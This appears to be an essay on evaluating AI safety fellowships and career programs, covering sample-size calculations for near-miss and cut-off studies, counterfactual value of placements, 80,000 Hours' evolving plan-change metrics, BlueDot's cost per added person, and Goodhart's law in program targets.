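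Someone who had managed technical hiring also worried that interviewers can give the same score for different reasons, and that their standards drift as the panel changes. Some noise in the scores is harmless within one round, and even makes applicants near the line more alike. But it matters a great deal when an evaluator combines programs, because a 7 at one may be a 5 at another. The evaluator should then follow Bol and colleagues and use each applicant's rank above or below the line in their own round.

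A program that runs its own study could quietly drop it if the results were bad. Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the outcome definitions and the planned analysis, with a date, before anyone sees the data.

### How many people it takes

Suppose that 40% of near-miss applicants are working in AI safety after 18 months, and that the program raises this to 60% for the people it admits. A small study could easily miss even this large effect, because luck also moves the percentages. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is

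n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With 40% and 60%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 95

So the study needs about 95 people on each side, or 190 altogether. Smaller effects need far more, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number:

| Share in the field, without and with the program | People per group, simple comparison | People per side, cut-off design |
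|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 | 380 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 1,540 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,531 | About 6,100 |

The cut-off design needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison because it estimates a value at the end of a line. A simple comparison uses each group's average, to which everyone contributes equally. With a cut-off, the evaluator fits a line through the applicants on each side and reads off its height at the cut-off, where the data for that side stop. An error in the slope has its largest effect at the ends of the line. If scores are spread evenly, the variance of the estimate is four times that of an average from the same number of people, so the design needs four times as many people to be equally precise.

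The figures in the last column also assume that everyone above the line takes part and nobody below it does. At Teach For America, crossing the line raised participation by only 36 percentage points. A 20-point effect would then show up as a jump of about 7 points. To detect it, the study would need 380 ÷ 0.36², or about 2,900 people on each side, which is more than the number of participants any AI safety fellowship has had.

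One cohort is too small for even the simple comparison. With 30 people from an ARENA bootcamp and 30 near-miss applicants, the chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 60% is about 35%. If the observed difference were 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +45 points. The Animal Advocacy Careers trial of advice calls had the same problem. With about 67 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more in a yes-or-no outcome, but most of the differences it reported for single actions were around 10 points.

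The commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism feared that funders would take an inconclusive result to mean that a program doesn't work. A program can make this mistake less likely by publishing the range of estimated effects instead of a verdict. A range from −5 to +45 shows that the program probably isn't doing harm and might be doing a lot of good, and the next cohort's results can narrow that range.

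Because these programs reject far more people than they admit, they can compare each admitted applicant with several who narrowly missed out, which reduces the number of admitted applicants they need. With three near-miss applicants for every admitted one, about 63 admitted people would be enough instead of 95. But going further down the list brings in people who are less like those who got in.

Small programs can reach a large enough sample by pooling cohorts. If each cohort contributed the 10 people just above its line and the 10 just below, ten cohorts would give 100 on each side, enough to detect the 20-point effect in a simple comparison. ARENA's five bootcamps from late 2024 to mid-2026 would provide half of those cohorts once the most recent participants reach 18 months. LASR Labs has smaller cohorts and would need several years to reach that sample alone. But a pooled study estimates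 an average across programs, so it couldn't distinguish a good program from a useless one until it had enough people to compare them.

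## Valuing the moves a program causes

A near-miss study might show that a fellowship caused 10 people to enter AI safety. The field may still have gained less than 10 people's work, because someone nearly as good might otherwise be doing some of their jobs.

### Who else would have taken the job

A placement adds a whole person's work only if the graduate would not have entered the field without the program and the employer would not have filled the post equally well with someone else. Cut-off designs and lotteries deal with the first condition. The second depends on the employer's other candidates, whom program staff never meet.

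Suppose 2 of the 10 took posts that would have stayed empty for a year, and the other 8 each beat a runner-up who would have done the job 90% as well. In that year, their employers gained

2 × 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.8

years of work. The runners-up also matter. If 2 of them go on to fill other posts that would have stayed empty, the field gains another 1.8 years, for a total of 4.6. If they all return to their old careers, the gain stays at 2.8.

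People can take this argument too far. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours once presented an overly simple version of it, and says in *Our mistakes* that it is concerned some readers turned down jobs at high-impact organizations as a result. The first choice for a research post may be much better than the second, and only the employer can know whether that is so.

A program can therefore ask the employer, soon after the hire, whether another candidate would have received an offer and whether, if the graduate had said no, the employer would have hired that person, advertised again or left the post empty. These questions are about the hiring round, so they are easier to answer candidly than a question about how valuable the new colleague is.

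For its *Half-year update* (2026), 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, people who had come through the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. This share is more useful than the placement count for judging whether someone else could have filled the jobs. If nearly four-fifths of the top candidates came from elsewhere, many of these employers would probably have found someone good without the board.

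80,000 Hours also searches for candidates on behalf of employers. The 15 hires it counted in the first half of 2025 were people whom the employer had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. This shows that the employers would have missed these candidates, but they might have hired others, so it does not show that the roles would probably have gone unfilled, as 80,000 Hours (2025) concludes. Roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles 80,000 Hours searches for were never in its database, according to *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, 2026), so employers often find someone elsewhere.

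Asking employers how much money a hire is worth to them is riskier. 80,000 Hours ran such a survey and later decided it should have been more skeptical of the answers. It had given too little thought to how much senior staff time a new recruit can take up, which may be the largest cost of hiring a junior researcher.

### Benefits that a count of filled posts misses

Some programs mainly aim to get people into the field sooner. Someone who arrives 18 months early adds at most 18 months of work, and they might have spent that time learning something useful elsewhere. When 80,000 Hours valued such speed-ups, it did not properly subtract the skills and reputation people would have built in the meantime. But if advanced AI is only a few years away, as Ryan Kidd of MATS expects, a month of safety work now could be worth more than a month later. Getting someone into a contested post sooner still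 adds little if the runner-up was ready to start.

A fellowship can also help employers choose whom to hire. The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's endorsement, than on credentials, interviews or publications. A fellowship can supply this evidence even if the fellow learns nothing, helping employers fill the same number of jobs with better candidates.

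Interviewees disagreed about how long it takes to judge a fellow's research ability. Some thought that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A program that claims to help employers choose whom to hire could have mentors rate every fellow on the same scale, and the program could ask employers a year later whether the ratings were right.

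Founders are less likely to displace anyone, because they create jobs instead of competing for them, though they do compete for grants and experienced staff. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, cites a MATS figure that 10% of alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organizations. Żurek guesses that the field gains a few dozen organizations a year at most and that perhaps only a few of them have much effect. A program should therefore record what its alumni's organizations are doing two or three years later.

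A program can also move someone to a job that suits them better. Research managers are particularly hard to find, according to Żurek, and a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. If an average researcher becomes a good manager because of a fellowship, the field is better off even though the number of people in it doesn't change.

### How 80,000 Hours has counted career changes

80,000 Hours has spent over a decade trying to put a value on changes like these. Its first measure was the "significant plan change," a 20% shift in someone's plans that was plausibly due to 80,000 Hours. It could track these changes from month to month without waiting for careers to unfold. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted 107 by December 2013.

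Of the 107 people, 39 were "earning to give," or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. They had donated £200,000 so far and expected to donate over £2.5 million in the next three years, £700,000 of which they attributed to 80,000 Hours. An estimate of the organization's value therefore depended heavily on whether people would carry out their intentions.

The 20% shift was hard to measure. Someone who went from 80% to 100% sure of the same career technically qualified, though 80,000 Hours never counted such cases. *New definition of a significant plan change*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2015, replaced the percentage with a test that was easier to apply. People had to report that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their impact. The same person now reported the new plan, judged whether 80,000 Hours had caused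 it, and judged its value. 80,000 Hours meant to check the two judgments separately every year or two.

A simple count also gave a small change the same weight as a large one. 80,000 Hours therefore began to report "impact-adjusted significant plan changes," in which each change scored 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points according to how much good it expected its own contribution to do. A typical 1 was a pledge to give away 10% of one's income, which need not involve a new job at all. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded the following, before small deductions for downgrades and harmful changes:

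| Score | People | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The bottom two rows contain 1% of the people and nearly half the points, so misjudging a few of them could change the total substantially. The scores also included plans that people had not yet carried out. 80,000 Hours (2016) counted three people who each intended to donate over $100 million in their lifetimes. Staff lowered the score if someone did not follow through, and by 2018 had downgraded nine changes that once scored 10.

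To turn points into money, 80,000 Hours asked donors and researchers what it was worth to get someone into a 100-point role a few years early. They typically said $1 million to $3 million. All its work up to then had taken $3.2 million and 27 years of staff time and produced about 6,000 points. That is roughly $53,000 (80,000 Hours gives $45,000) and 0.45 years of staff time per 100 points. The work therefore appeared to be worth far more than was spent on it, though 80,000 Hours warned that the method might overstate its impact.

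The points were too high. Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving contacted some of the people whose career changes had scored highest and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Five changes that had scored 100 or more failed the stricter standard that followed. Staff had also applied the scale inconsistently. In 2018 they became stricter about what deserved a 10, which made that year's total for the category about 20% too low. Many donors had not found the points useful, and the points often did not help 80,000 Hours set its own priorities.

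80,000 Hours decided in 2019 to replace the points with two measures. For the few most important cases, it would estimate discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, or DIPYs. These are roughly the years of work a person adds to a top cause, adjusted for how much good the work does, with later years counting for less. To make the estimates, staff interviewed the person and sometimes people who could judge their work. This method suited a situation where a few people account for most of the value, but it took hundreds of hours and the results arrived years late. Raters often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings. The case studies were confidential, so outsiders could not check them. People may also have been generous to the staff who had advised them, and for one round 80,000 Hours had a third party do the interviews.

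For everyone else, 80,000 Hours would count "criteria-based plan changes," using fixed rules meant to make rating faster and more consistent. People met the criteria if they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria.

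This was an improvement, because it required a career move instead of a plan for one. But 266 is not the number of moves that 80,000 Hours caused. If the chance was exactly 30% for everyone, the expected number is

266 × 0.30 ≈ 80

The moves also varied greatly in value. Staff judged 19 to be the most impressive and another 69 to be moderately impressive. 80,000 Hours was not sure that the total value would depend mainly on the few most valuable moves, so it also planned to estimate the value of a random sample.

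Since then, 80,000 Hours has mostly published figures that are quick to collect. Its 2025 review gives hours of engagement, advice calls and clicks on job advertisements, but says other things matter too. It also reports that 142 people found opportunities through the job board in 2024, including some volunteer projects and grants. By May 2026, a central team was evaluating its impact, and 80,000 Hours (2026) still assumed that a few people often account for much of the value. Its donation page describes hundreds of plan changes and values the average one at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If most of that value comes from a few people, the average is a poor guide to what a typical plan change is worth.

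A small program can value career moves without a points system by counting them under a fixed rule, then having two people independently study the few that seem to matter most.

### What one more person costs

A funder may prefer to ask what it costs to add one person to the field. BlueDot's 2022 course is a good case, because BlueDot Impact published both its results and its cost, roughly £440 per student. For 342 people, the total is

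342 × £440 ≈ £150,000

| Who counts as added | People | Cost per person | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field after getting a place | 105 | About £1,430 | Nobody would have entered without the course |
| Only those who had expressed no interest in such a career | 20 | About £7,500 | None of these 20 would have entered without it, and the other 85 would have entered just as soon |

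The first assumption is hard to believe, since 85 of the 105 had already wanted to work in AI safety and the field was growing quickly. The second credits the course with all of the other 20, but BlueDot believes only that most of them would not be in the field otherwise. If the true number is 15, the cost rises to about £10,000. The £7,500 figure also leaves out any benefit to the 85, who BlueDot says found useful roles sooner because of the course.

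If the 20 each stay in the field for five years and the 85 each arrived six months early, the course added 100 years of work from the first group and 42.5 from the second, at a cost of about £1,060 per added year of work. Without the early arrivals, the cost would be about £1,500 per year. These durations are invented, but a follow-up several years later could replace them with real ones.

None of these figures accounts for replacement. If half of the 20 took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the cost per person added doubles to about £15,000. BlueDot doesn't break down the £440. Its staff spent two weeks evaluating applications and three months on logistics, and if the £440 excludes their pay, every figure should be higher. The £440 also leaves out the cost of the more expensive programs that some participants presumably took before they found a job.

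### Which people the field is short of

How much a placement adds depends on whether employers can easily find someone else, and for junior researchers they increasingly can. Żurek reports that research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. That is about twice the estimated size of the whole field in 2025, though some people will do more than one fellowship. She finds that the field already has strong programs for young researchers but lacks senior researchers to supervise them.

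Kairos made a similar case in April 2026 in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. It had heard that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Posts for program managers, operations staff and other generalists often attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five of them come from people who meet the core requirements. Research fellowships greatly outnumber programs for generalists, which train only about 300 people a year.

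These figures rest on Kairos's experience, conversations with about 30 leaders and hiring rounds that it doesn't identify. The same post announced Kairos's Generator Residency, a program for generalists, so Kairos had a reason to describe a shortage of them. But it also runs SPAR, which trains researchers, and the argument doesn't help that program. Kairos has since started the residency, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first residents' projects, which include workshops for experienced professionals and support for university groups.

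An outstanding junior researcher may still add a lot, even if an average one mostly takes a place from someone similar. According to Żurek, many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that organizers don't see an unlimited supply of strong applicants. They may also overlook good ones, since some programs receive thousands of applications and can spend little time on each. Kairos itself is expanding its support for university groups with part of a new $50 million grant, because its most promising early-career participants now become useful sooner than it had expected.

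Junior generalists may not be scarce either. *AI safety is maturing* suggests that plenty of motivated juniors want to enter the field and that employers are short of experienced people. In reply to Żurek's review, one reader pointed out that environmental, labor and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people who know how to build a movement. Employers may therefore be causing some of the shortage by insisting on people who already know AI safety. Employers answer that a program manager who doesn't understand the field will miss important opportunities.

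Żurek acknowledges that she had been around AI safety for only four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving staff, and found almost nothing public about hiring for policy work. Hiring needs may also change before today's fellows are established. The organizations that MATS interviewed still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but expected to need fewer junior people for this work within two to five years as AI took over more of it.

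For now, a funder should value an ordinary junior placement at little more than the difference between the work of the person hired and what the runner-up would have done. A senior researcher who can supervise three juniors contributes more than their own work, because the employer can then hire three people it would otherwise have turned away.

### Alumni who join frontier AI companies

Some placements may do harm. Capabilities work is the clearest case, but critics also worry about alumni on frontier companies' safety teams.

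Kidd has defended MATS with an argument about proportions. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from 10 to 7. If the balance between the two groups is what matters, even a program that sends half its alumni into capabilities work does good. Kidd puts the ratio of MATS alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities roles at 8 to 1, which is much better than an even split.

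The argument fails if safety work helps companies build more powerful systems. One commenter on Kairos's announcement imagined that keeping AI progress at its current speed takes nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. In that scenario, capabilities jobs pay so well that companies can always fill them, so a shortage of safety researchers limits progress, and training more of them would speed up AI development. Other critics fear that companies will learn to make today's models reliable enough to sell without learning to control much more capable ones.

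A university group organizer replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the risks, helps them think about whether to work at these companies, and also supports policy work. The critic wanted something stronger, a serious effort to encourage people to leave if they conclude that they are making matters worse.

Defenders sometimes add that a company would have hired someone else for a capabilities job anyway, which probably reduces the harm. But these companies also have many applicants for their safety teams, so a program that counts less harm from its capabilities placements for this reason must also count less benefit from its safety placements. 80,000 Hours regrets having let readers think that being replaceable makes it acceptable to take a harmful job for its indirect benefits.

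Funders who disagree about these questions can still use the same numbers. With eight safety placements for every capabilities placement, the placements do good overall unless the average capabilities placement does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety placement does good. If a quarter of the safety jobs are at frontier companies, and a funder thinks those jobs do no good, the threshold falls from eight to six. It falls further if the funder thinks those jobs do harm.

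### When the measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can stop working once people try to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In 2017, 80,000 Hours aimed to triple its impact-adjusted points while also producing more changes worth 10 points or more. Those larger changes took one to three years to produce, and the projects it had planned were better at producing changes worth 1 point. It abandoned the target halfway through the year. Although nobody had cheated, the target had rewarded quick, small changes over the larger ones the organization wanted.

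Something similar happened with 80,000 Hours' advertising. The organization spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, and the results generally met or exceeded its expectations. In 2025 it looked more closely at whom the ads had attracted and found too few promising users for the money. It decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million to $1 million a year.

A training program that depends on its placement rate would be more tempted to admit people who were about to get jobs anyway, turn away a good applicant with visa trouble, or press a graduate to accept the first offer. Staff might also encourage someone to stay who has realized that the work doesn't suit them. Each of these could raise the placement rate while reducing what the program adds.

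The choice of measure would have affected BlueDot's incentives. If a funder had judged BlueDot by the £1,430 figure, BlueDot could have improved it most easily by admitting more people who already planned to enter the field. Using the £7,500 figure instead would have rewarded BlueDot for finding people with no such plans, even if few of them were suited to the work. It would also have made applicants' answers about their plans more important and given staff a reason to record less interest than applicants had.

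The Generator Residency aims to place a majority of job-seeking residents in full-time roles at impactful organizations within 12 months of the program's end. This target is more careful because it has a deadline and excludes part-time work. But Kairos and its partner can still decide who is "job-seeking" and which organizations are "impactful," so they should write down both definitions before the 12 months are up.

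A funder can make such targets safer by judging a program on placements, employers' accounts of their other candidates and the share of alumni still in the field after three years, since a program would struggle to inflate all three at once. It could also pick ten alumni at random each year and, with their permission, phone their employers. With these checks, staff would gain little from a placement that had added nothing.
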